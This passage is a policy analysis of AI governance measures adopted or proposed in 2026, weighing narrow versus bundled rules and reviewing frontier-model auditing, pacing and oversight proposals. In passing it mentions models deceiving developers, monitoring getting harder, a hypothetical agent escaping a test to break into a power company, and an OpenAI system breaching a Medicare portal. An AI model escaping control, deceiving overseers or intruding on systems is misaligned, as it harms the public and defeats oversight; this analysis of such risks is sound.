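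| Financial Policy Committee (United Kingdom, 2013) | Can order the main financial regulators to use certain tools | Can give orders only about tools that the law lists |

The American council put four companies under Federal Reserve supervision. One of them, the insurer MetLife, sued, and in 2016 a judge overturned the decision, partly because the council had not considered the cost to the company. By late 2018, the council had released the other three. The European board warned eight countries about their housing markets in 2016. Three years later, it concluded that six had not done enough.

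An AI board that could only warn could expect similar results, but one that could give orders to the regulators of labs, online content and AI taxes would itself concentrate power. The British arrangement is a reasonable compromise, because the committee can give orders, but only about a short list of tools. For everything else, an AI board could require agencies to act or explain publicly by a deadline why they haven't. It should also be able to demand data directly from labs, so that it doesn't depend on the agencies it checks.

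### A narrow first step

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the usual example of a narrow treaty that grew. It began with eight chemicals that damage the ozone layer and now covers nearly a hundred. Every UN member state has joined. Several of its rules helped it to expand:

- Expert panels assess the science at least every four years.
- Members can tighten the limits on chemicals already in the treaty by a two-thirds vote, and the new limits bind everyone without another round of ratification. Adding a new chemical still takes an amendment.
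- Members restrict trade in the chemicals with countries outside the treaty, which gave those countries a reason to join.
- Since 1990, a fund has paid developing countries' costs.

The treaty also affected another risk, because many companies replaced the banned chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which don't harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016, 29 years after the first treaty, members agreed to phase these down. Governments can therefore expand a narrow measure to deal with its side effects, but this may take decades.

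Keohane and Victor think the Montreal Protocol succeeded mainly because substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals turned out to be very cheap, partly as a result of regulation that encouraged companies to look for them. AI labs have no cheap substitute for a more capable model, so each extension of a treaty limiting the pace of AI development would probably meet more resistance than the last.

Two of Keohane and Victor's other examples are more encouraging. The North Pacific fur seal treaty worked because only a few countries were involved and could watch one another. Rules against oil pollution worked much better once major ports could turn away ships that broke them. There are few frontier labs, and they all need advanced chips, so a first agreement could cover only those labs and deny chips to any that refused to comply.

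### Risks that nobody owns

Narrow measures leave gaps, so someone has to check which risks no institution is handling. The study of large companies by Saeri and colleagues is a useful place to start. It found almost no mention of racing or concentrated power. Only three of the 100 largest companies acknowledged inequality and unemployment, and none acknowledged the loss of consensus reality, while 41 acknowledged discrimination by AI and 35 acknowledged weapons and cyberattacks.

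Companies were also no more likely to acknowledge a risk when experts considered their role especially responsible for it. Of the 13 general-purpose AI developers in this group, 11 acknowledged discrimination but only two acknowledged misalignment, in which AI acts against human goals. Some kind of safeguard was reported by 71 of the 100 companies, but they rarely gave enough detail to show which risk it addressed. An outsider could not use these statements to identify anyone in charge of the four risks.

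A risk has an owner if some office measures it, has a tool to reduce it and must answer for the results. Economic disruption comes closest to having an owner, because labour and finance ministries already track jobs and tax revenue. Election and media regulators cover parts of public information. Competition authorities can act on a company's power in its market, but usually not on its political power or on a president's control of military AI. Racing is an unusual case because the agencies with the most authority over competition are meant to protect it.

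Saeri and colleagues suggest three levels of reporting. All large companies would report on a common core of risks, some would also report on risks specific to their sector, and some on risks specific to their role in AI. A regulator could use the third level to make developers report on racing, for example by listing every safety test they shortened before a release. But a developer can't be responsible for the race as a whole, so a public body would have to collect the reports and act on them. Someone also needs to be responsible for each link between risks, and a simple way to assign this is to write the name of an office beside each arrow on the map.

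### What to do first, and when to review it

Legislatures can't do everything at once, and the most harmful link isn't always the most urgent. A link that removes the ability to act later should usually come first. Suppose a legislature has time for one bill now and another in five years:

| Bill | Chance of passing now | Chance of passing in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Make government AI systems obey the law instead of a person | 60% | 20% |
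| Fund retraining | 50% | 50% |

The bill on government systems is less likely to pass if it goes second, because the people it would restrain will have gained power by then. The legislature can expect to pass 1.1 of the two bills on average if it takes this bill first, but only 0.7 if it takes it second. If the bills are equally valuable, the one on government systems should therefore go first.

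Inspectors' access to labs and secure funding for regulators and courts should come early because later measures depend on them. Tax rates can wait longer because a legislature can change them every year. Supporters often say that a bill must pass now or it never will. They should have to explain what will make a later vote harder and what signs would show that this is already happening.

A trigger saves time by bringing a stricter rule into force without a new vote. For example, a law could give auditors extra powers as soon as two companies supply more than half of a government's AI systems. The figure should come from procurement records rather than the companies. Tests of a model may be an unreliable basis for a trigger, as METR got three very different answers for GPT-5.6 Sol.

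When two rules offset each other, the order in which they expire matters. In the example with 1.09 units of pacing and 0.55 of oversight, concentration would rise by 1.09 if the oversight rule expired first. If the pacing rule expired first, race risk would end up 0.27 above where it started, but concentration would fall. Concentration of power is often harder to reverse than an increase in speed, so the pacing rule should not outlast the oversight rule. Annual reviews make more sense for AI than the four-year cycle used for the ozone layer, which would be too long, though a slow feedback loop may not show up in the first few.

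### The case for staying narrow

Many policymakers would reject bundles altogether, with good reason. Labs would oppose limits on the speed of AI development, online platforms would oppose rules on content, and cloud companies would oppose a new tax. A bill that combined these measures would face opposition from all three groups. If a bill has five parts and each has an independent 80% chance of surviving its opponents, the chance that all five survive is only 33%. As separate bills with the same odds, four of the five would pass on average. A narrow law is also easier to evaluate because it has one aim, so officials can't excuse failure by pointing to progress on another.

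The arithmetic doesn't account for vote trading. A part that would fail alone may pass in a bundle because some people vote for it in exchange for something else, as in Sebenius's analysis. With separate bills, there is also a risk that only the wrong half passes. If the pacing and oversight bills each have an independent 80% chance of passing, there is a 16% chance that only the pacing bill passes and concentration rises with nothing to offset it.

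A legislature can avoid that outcome without bundling the two rules by stating that the pacing rule takes effect only once the oversight rule is in force. Opponents of oversight could then block both, however, so the chance that the pacing rule takes effect would fall from 80% to 64%. The condition is worth adding only if the side effect is large.

On balance, the case for narrow measures is stronger than the case for a comprehensive law, provided that someone monitors the links between risks. Combining measures makes sense when they offset each other's side effects or when issues have to be traded to win enough votes. Even then, a bundle of two or three measures gives opponents far less to attack than a law that tries to cover every AI risk.

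### Signs that an arrangement is failing

Any of the three arrangements can fail for years while officials hold meetings and publish reports. These signs would appear fairly early:

| Arrangement | Signs of failure |
|---|---|
| One comprehensive law or treaty | Negotiators reopen settled parts to win votes on unrelated ones; a leading AI country stays out because of one clause; officials know that a rule is wrong but cannot change it |
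| Separate measures with a board to watch the links | Agencies keep explaining instead of acting; companies move to the most lenient regulator; two rules make contradictory demands and nobody resolves them |
| A narrow first step | Review dates pass without a decision; the harm moves to activities outside the rule; companies that accepted the first step campaign against the second |

The person who looks for these signs should not also run the arrangement, because the chair of a stalled negotiation has a strong incentive to call it promising.

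## Reviewing the AI governance measures of 2026

Most of the AI measures that governments and labs adopted or proposed in 2026 are narrow. They also concentrate on the same few dangers, mainly cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. To see what they do about the four risks and the links between them, a reviewer can ask five questions about each:

1. Whom does it bind?
2. Which of the four risks does it name?
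3. Which links does it act on?
4. What side effects are likely?
5. What would show that it works?

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of its single page, which commits each company to four layers of control:

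1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and stop it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

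None of the four layers mentions racing, public information, concentrated power or jobs. Nobody can enforce the Accord in court, and Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign it.

The Accord mostly improves what a company knows about itself. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The auditor's findings go to the board, and none of the layers sends them to a regulator. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the Accord sets no common auditor or test method. METR's three results for GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that two auditors could disagree about the same model while both companies kept their word. The Accord also sets no limit on speed, and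 Gan's model suggests that audits alone leave the incentive to race in place.

Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, views the Accord more favourably. Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, he considers it in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, though it leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered. The Accord was certainly quick, since companies could start work on the four layers the next day, while New York's law on frontier AI, signed in December 2025, takes effect only in January 2027.

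The main side effect to watch for is that the Accord could give six large companies the power to draft the rules for their future competitors. These signatories will meet regularly to write safety standards, and the Accord leaves open the possibility that governments will later turn its controls into law. Publishing the drafts and inviting smaller developers to the meetings would reduce the companies' control over the rules, with few drawbacks.

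It would be a good sign if a company delayed a release because of an auditor's finding and disclosed the finding. If no auditor reports a failure at any of the six companies within a year, the most likely explanation is weak auditing, given how many incidents OpenAI and Anthropic had in 2026 alone.

### Binding law in the EU and three American states

The EU's AI Act of 2024 binds any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. It places extra duties on companies whose models could cause large-scale harm, and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) could do so. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

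Companies can show that they comply by following a Code of Practice. Those that sign its chapter on safety and security must always assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, which includes distorting the beliefs of large populations through persuasion or deception

Harmful manipulation overlaps with degraded information, so the Code comes closer to addressing one of the four risks than the Accord does. It might lead a developer to test before release how well its chatbot argues for false political claims. But Meta declined to sign the Code when it appeared in 2025. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act, though it can propose its own way of doing so.

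The Act may also fail to cover models that a lab uses only for its own research, because its duties apply mainly to models on the market. A lab that delayed a release to avoid scrutiny could still use the model to build the next one.

The Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring, exam marking and decisions about public benefits, require providers to design these systems so that a person can understand and override their decisions. This would address a link described in *Gradual Disempowerment*, in which people lose influence because nobody can overrule automated institutions. The duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU moved most of them to 2 December 2027 and those for AI inside regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Employers and agencies will therefore have at least 16 more months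 to build automated decisions into their routines before the rules apply. A regulator could check whether the duties work by counting how often staff overrule a system. A rate near zero would probably mean that staff approve whatever the system suggests, though it could also mean that the system is excellent.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires the largest frontier developers to publish their safety protocols, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, and not punish employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act is similar but allows only 72 hours for reporting. Anthropic backed both laws, as well as Illinois's SB 315, which The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes as another transparency bill.

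These laws address the relationship between developers and regulators, where the evidence that bad information blocks coordination is strongest. OpenAI's breach of the Australian Medicare portal is a useful test of how much they help. SB 53 counts an incident as critical if, for example, loss of control of a model causes death or injury, or the model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The Medicare breach hurt nobody, so it would probably not qualify. Even if it did, SB 53 would require OpenAI to report it to California, not Australia.

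SB 53's penalties are also small, at up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic, with reported revenue of $65 billion a year, takes in that much about every eight minutes. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be close to $2 billion.

A transparency law can also produce documents that reveal little about what a company does. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, one for the law and the other "for real". He doubts that any specification for a risk report could stop a determined company from gaming it. California can still respond through how it applies the law, and Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects those choices to affect AI governance well beyond the state. California could start by asking each developer to explain every difference between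 the document it files and the policy its staff follow. The law is working if regulators learn of most of the serious incidents from developers before the press reports them.

### What federal officials can see and block

Congress has passed no comparable federal law, but the White House already influences model releases. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary testing programme for frontier models. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* argues that the programme became compulsory licensing in practice, without a standard for companies to meet. Publishing a standard would make the officials' power easier to check without weakening the safety test.

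A bill in Congress, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would take a gentler approach. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, it would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, to track how far AI systems develop later models by themselves. Evaluators could request companies' internal measurements. The bill wouldn't slow companies down, but it would show officials what happens inside labs before release, which tests of finished models can't do. It would also create very little new power, since the center could ask for data but not stop a project. The bill would succeed if it led to an official estimate of AI's share of AI research that didn't simply repeat the companies' own figures.

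### The channel between the United States and China

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). These arrangements place no duties on any lab.

An incident channel would do more to prevent escalation than to slow the race to develop AI. If an American agent escaped a test and broke into a Chinese power company, for example, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack, and a report through the channel could prevent that misunderstanding. But the report wouldn't reveal how fast either side is developing AI, which is the information that helps the rivals in Fudenberg and Koh's model slow down together.

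The channel's side effects are probably minor, though a government might withhold details that reveal what its models can do. The channel works if one government uses it to report an accident before the other finds out for itself, while regular meetings would be weak evidence that it works.

### How Amodei's proposals changed between June and November

Amodei published three sets of proposals in six months, and they cover noticeably different risks.

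Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* came out in June with two policy frameworks. The Decoder reports that the framework for frontier AI would apply to developers that train a model with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending test would cover a rich lab that had not yet sold anything. These developers would have to let qualified outsiders test their models for cyber and biological threats, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. They would also have to publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days. A government agency could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

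Fines would depend on worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations, according to Quartz (2026). This would avoid the weakness in California's fixed penalty.

The second framework dealt with jobs. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) lists capital accounts, wage insurance, tax incentives and a larger social safety net. Capital accounts would give people a stake in investments, and wage insurance usually pays part of the difference when someone who has lost a job takes a lower-paid one. The June package covered both safety testing and help for displaced workers, but in separate frameworks, so Congress could pass one and ignore the other. One way to connect them might be a clause that automatically raised wage insurance when employment in exposed jobs fell below a set level.

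Attention to state power was also greatest in June. In *Dario’s Treebeard Problem*, Ojha describes suggestions to limit domestic autonomous weapons, restrict data brokers, place safeguards on government use of AI, and give citizens a right to use AI when they deal with the state. These measures would help stop a leader from replacing reluctant officials and soldiers with obedient machines.

By autumn, attention had turned to the speed of AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, set out three steps: placing evaluators inside the labs, cooperation on pace between democratic governments and industry, and coordination with China while keeping export controls on chips. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlined five principles for legislation.

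| | June | September | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety testing | Compulsory outside tests; an agency can block a model | Evaluators with the access of an employee | Risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, all in law |
| Speed | Automated research is one of four areas for testing | Industry and governments agree on a pace | Limits on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier |
| Displaced workers | A separate framework | Not among the three steps | Not among the five principles |
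| Abuse of state power | Limits on weapons and surveillance | Not among the three steps | Not among the five principles |

Amodei's later lists leave out workers, but he may not have abandoned the idea, since an essay about safety law need not repeat everything. Still, a legislator who worked only from November's list would write a bill that omits jobs. A shorter bill may be easier to pass, which is the usual advantage of narrow design.

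Zvi quotes two further conditions from the November essay. A federal law should mostly set a minimum that states can exceed, and a company that obeys it should remain liable for harm it causes through carelessness. Both protect against capture, because states and courts could still act if the largest labs weakened the federal rules.

Senator Bernie Sanders wants to go much further and has called for an immediate pause in developing more powerful AI. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

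Outside auditors also need reliable ways to test AI systems. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviewed a proposed federal framework in June and found that its most important requirements relied on methods that did not exist yet, including measures of self-improvement and loss of control. It expected these methods to take several years to develop. The same problem would affect Amodei's first two principles, so a law should fund the development of these methods before it penalizes anyone for failing a test.

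### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published a post with two principles, which Mint's *People must remain in control of the future* quotes. The first is that there should be limits on how far AI surpasses people, which can rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. The second is that developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before they pass each capability threshold.

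The proposal names two of the four risks more directly than any of the laws do. OpenAI wants common standards because a cautious lab otherwise falls behind its rivals, and it gives its own September pause as an example. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI also wants many companies to succeed, arguing that competition helps prevent concentrated power. In September, Altman had said that AI could go catastrophically wrong in two ways, through concentrated power or loss of control (The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* gives his statement at length).

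OpenAI proposes to set the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A lower perplexity means better predictions. If a model assigns an average probability (a geometric mean) of one in four to each piece of text that actually comes next, its perplexity is 4.

Perplexity has serious problems as a legal limit. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that labs' figures are hard to compare. One reason is that models divide text into pieces of different lengths. Suppose two models each give a sentence a probability of one in a million. If one divides the sentence into six pieces and the other into three, their perplexities are 10 and 100, although both predicted it equally well. A regulator could correct for this by measuring perplexity per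 character on the same secret text for every model.

The other problem, which is harder to fix, is that perplexity misses improvements from methods such as step-by-step reasoning, as Pachocki also concedes. A lab that had reached the limit could therefore keep making its model more capable with these methods. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from the company's internal code.

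OpenAI suggests basing the first threshold on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, which it has found harder as models improve. This is a sensible starting point because a failure of monitoring would make most other evidence about the model unreliable. But the post leaves open who would enforce the limits and what governments would do. The proposal would be much more useful if OpenAI published a specific threshold and the test result that would make it stop.

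### A full review of the 60- to 90-day wait

Amodei's waiting period is the most specific of November's proposals, so it suits a complete review. It would require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model could help improve later ones. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that an agency could extend the wait.

The measure would bind frontier labs in the United States. Anthropic already follows a shorter version, with a 14-day wait and an exemption for safety work.

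The proposal targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human involvement. It addresses only one of the four risks, racing.

**Which links it acts on.** It acts on two:

| | Racing makes itself faster | Racing leaves regulators ignorant |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | A better model speeds up the research that produces the next one | Each model is out of date before outsiders have finished studying it |
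| Type | Feedback loop | Lost capacity to respond |
| What people would see if it were absent | Labs with better models improve them no faster | Evaluators understand models equally well however often they change |
| Evidence | Observed conduct: METR found Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help | Mostly a scenario, plus METR's trouble with a single model |

The wait would delay research by less than its full length, because a lab can still use its previous model. Suppose the next model takes 240 days of research without AI. The newest model doubles the speed of research, and the previous one makes it 1.6 times as fast.

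1. Without a wait, the lab finishes in 120 days.
2. With a wait of 90 days, it first does 144 days' worth of work with the previous model.
3. The other 96 days' worth takes 48 days with the newest one.
4. The total is 138 days, so a 90-day wait has cost the lab only 18.

In general, the delay is the wait multiplied by 1 − (old speed ÷ new speed), as long as the lab doesn't finish before the wait ends. If the newest model made research eight times as fast and the previous one twice as fast, the same wait would delay the lab by about 68 days. The rule therefore slows a sudden leap much more than steady progress, which suits its purpose.

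It also limits the loop to about four cycles a year if each model must wait 90 days before it works on the next.

| Wait | Delay if the new model is slightly better | Delay if it is a leap | Most turns of the loop in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 3 days | 11 days | 26 |
| 60 days | 12 days | 45 days | 6 |
| 90 days | 18 days | 68 days | 4 |

If each turn doubled the speed of research, six turns would multiply it by 64 and four by 16. Moving from 60 days to 90 would then add six days per model for a lab in ordinary times but make research four times slower in the worst case, which is a good argument for the longer wait. Anthropic's 14 days would allow so many turns that something else, such as a shortage of chips, would stop the loop first.

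Delay is useful only if someone learns from it. Anthropic's behaviour provides some evidence of how people would use the time, because it also postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. Even over a full six weeks, that would be more than 400 a day, so many were probably minor. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how many it would have fixed without the delay.

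The postponement is also evidence about whether labs slow down only after accidents, because Amodei says no incident prompted it. If so, it is a better example of voluntary caution than the summer's pauses. But it is not clear that rivals followed. Freedom Bunker notes that Google had released four frontier models since mid-October, and The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing advanced models after calling for restraint.

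Investors may be less of an obstacle than some people feared. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin expected financial markets to push the labs to move fast even if their leaders sincerely wanted to slow down. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% early on the day it announced the delay. One morning's trading is weak evidence, since many other things move share prices.

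**Side effects on racing.** A lab that makes a large advance would lose more time than a rival that makes a small one, so the rule could narrow the lead. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a narrower lead makes it harder for the leading lab to be cautious and still win. But a rule that applies to all labs also removes some of the reason to hurry, and it is unclear which effect would be larger. Labs might also release many small updates and claim that none of them is a new model.

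**Side effects on power.** Amodei says that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so if an agency extended only one lab's wait by 90 days, that lab's rivals could take the lead. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI but none about aligning the officials who would control it. He also expects large labs to write the rules, which is a form of regulatory capture. His first point is a good reason to limit the agency's discretion, but it doesn't show that the fixed wait is a mistake.

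**Side effects on information and jobs.** The proposed wait would give outside evaluators two or three months to study a model before the lab used it to help develop the next one. But the wait covers only the use of a model in research, so the lab could sell the model in the meantime. In one hypothetical scenario, the lab might also give customers the computing power that it could not use for research, and jobs might then change slightly faster.

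In the ordinary case above, an American lab would lose 54 days over three models, well under the 6- to 7-month lead over China that ChinaTalk estimated. The wait alone is therefore unlikely to put China ahead, though a series of leaps would cause a longer delay.

Nobody outside a lab can see which model its researchers are using, so the wait depends on embedded evaluators, and a legislature should require both together. Zvi warns that labs have not given evaluators quite the access employees have, because the labs want to protect their intellectual property. For this rule, evaluators would mostly need records showing which model did what work, and these are less sensitive than research findings.

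The wait mostly meets the criteria that Fist, Khan and colleagues propose in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. It would barely slow the spread of existing AI, and because it binds every American lab, it would not penalise the most careful one. It fits less well with their advice to avoid regulatory machinery that someone could misuse.

**Verdict.** A legislature should adopt the wait with four changes:

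1. Set it at 90 days.
2. Cap each extension at 90 days and require published reasons, with a quick appeal to a court.
3. Define a new model by the total training since the last one that served a wait, so that small updates add up.
4. End the rule after three years unless the legislature renews it.

If the rule works, evaluators should find no new model used in capability research before its permitted date, and they should at least occasionally find a problem that changes how a lab uses a model. If they have found no such problem after two years, either the models are safe or nobody is using the waiting period well, and the legislature should find out which before it renews the rule.

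### The measures in one table

The answers for the other measures are less detailed but follow the same questions.

| Measure | Whom it binds | Which of the four risks it names | Link it acts on | Main side effect to expect | Sign that it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Six companies, voluntarily | None | Racing to weaker safety work, slightly | Large companies write later rules | An audit delays a release |
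| EU duties for general-purpose models | Companies that offer models in the EU | Degraded information, in part | Poor information among regulators | Labs keep models internal | Tests for manipulation change a model before release |
| EU high-risk duties, delayed | Makers and users of AI for decisions about people | None | Automation to loss of human influence | Compliance costs favour large suppliers | Staff regularly overrule systems |
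| State transparency laws | Large frontier developers | None | Poor information among regulators | Documents written only for the law | Regulators hear before the press |
| US–China channel | Two governments | None directly | Poor information between rivals, about accidents only | Governments hide details | One side reports an accident first |
| Amodei's June frameworks (proposal) | Developers above a size threshold | Economic disruption and concentrated power | Racing to weaker safety work; job loss to loss of influence | An agency with power to block models | Tests stop a dangerous model, and displaced workers keep most of their income |
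| Amodei's November principles (proposal) | Frontier labs | Racing | The loop from better models to faster research | Extensions that favour one lab | The wait turns up problems in time |
| OpenAI's limits (proposal) | Frontier labs, if they agree | Racing and concentrated power | Racing to weaker safety work | Labs improve whatever the limit doesn't measure | A lab stops at a published threshold |

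### Links that no measure touches

None of the measures reduces the enormous profits that labs expect from getting ahead, so there would be constant pressure to weaken Amodei's wait and OpenAI's limits. A windfall clause or a tax on AI profits would address the cause of that pressure, but neither is among the September or November proposals.

The safety measures also don't address the link from company wealth to political influence. None of them limits what AI companies or their backers spend on elections through funds such as Leading the Future. A modest first step would be to require frontier labs to disclose what they spend on each bill that affects them. This would also provide the records needed to test whether racing drives lobbying.

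No measure in force protects regulators' budgets from a fall in tax revenue, for example by funding them through fees on the largest labs. In addition, no American law in the table requires government AI systems to obey the law instead of the person in charge. Amodei's June suggestions came closest, and measures of this kind become harder to pass with time.
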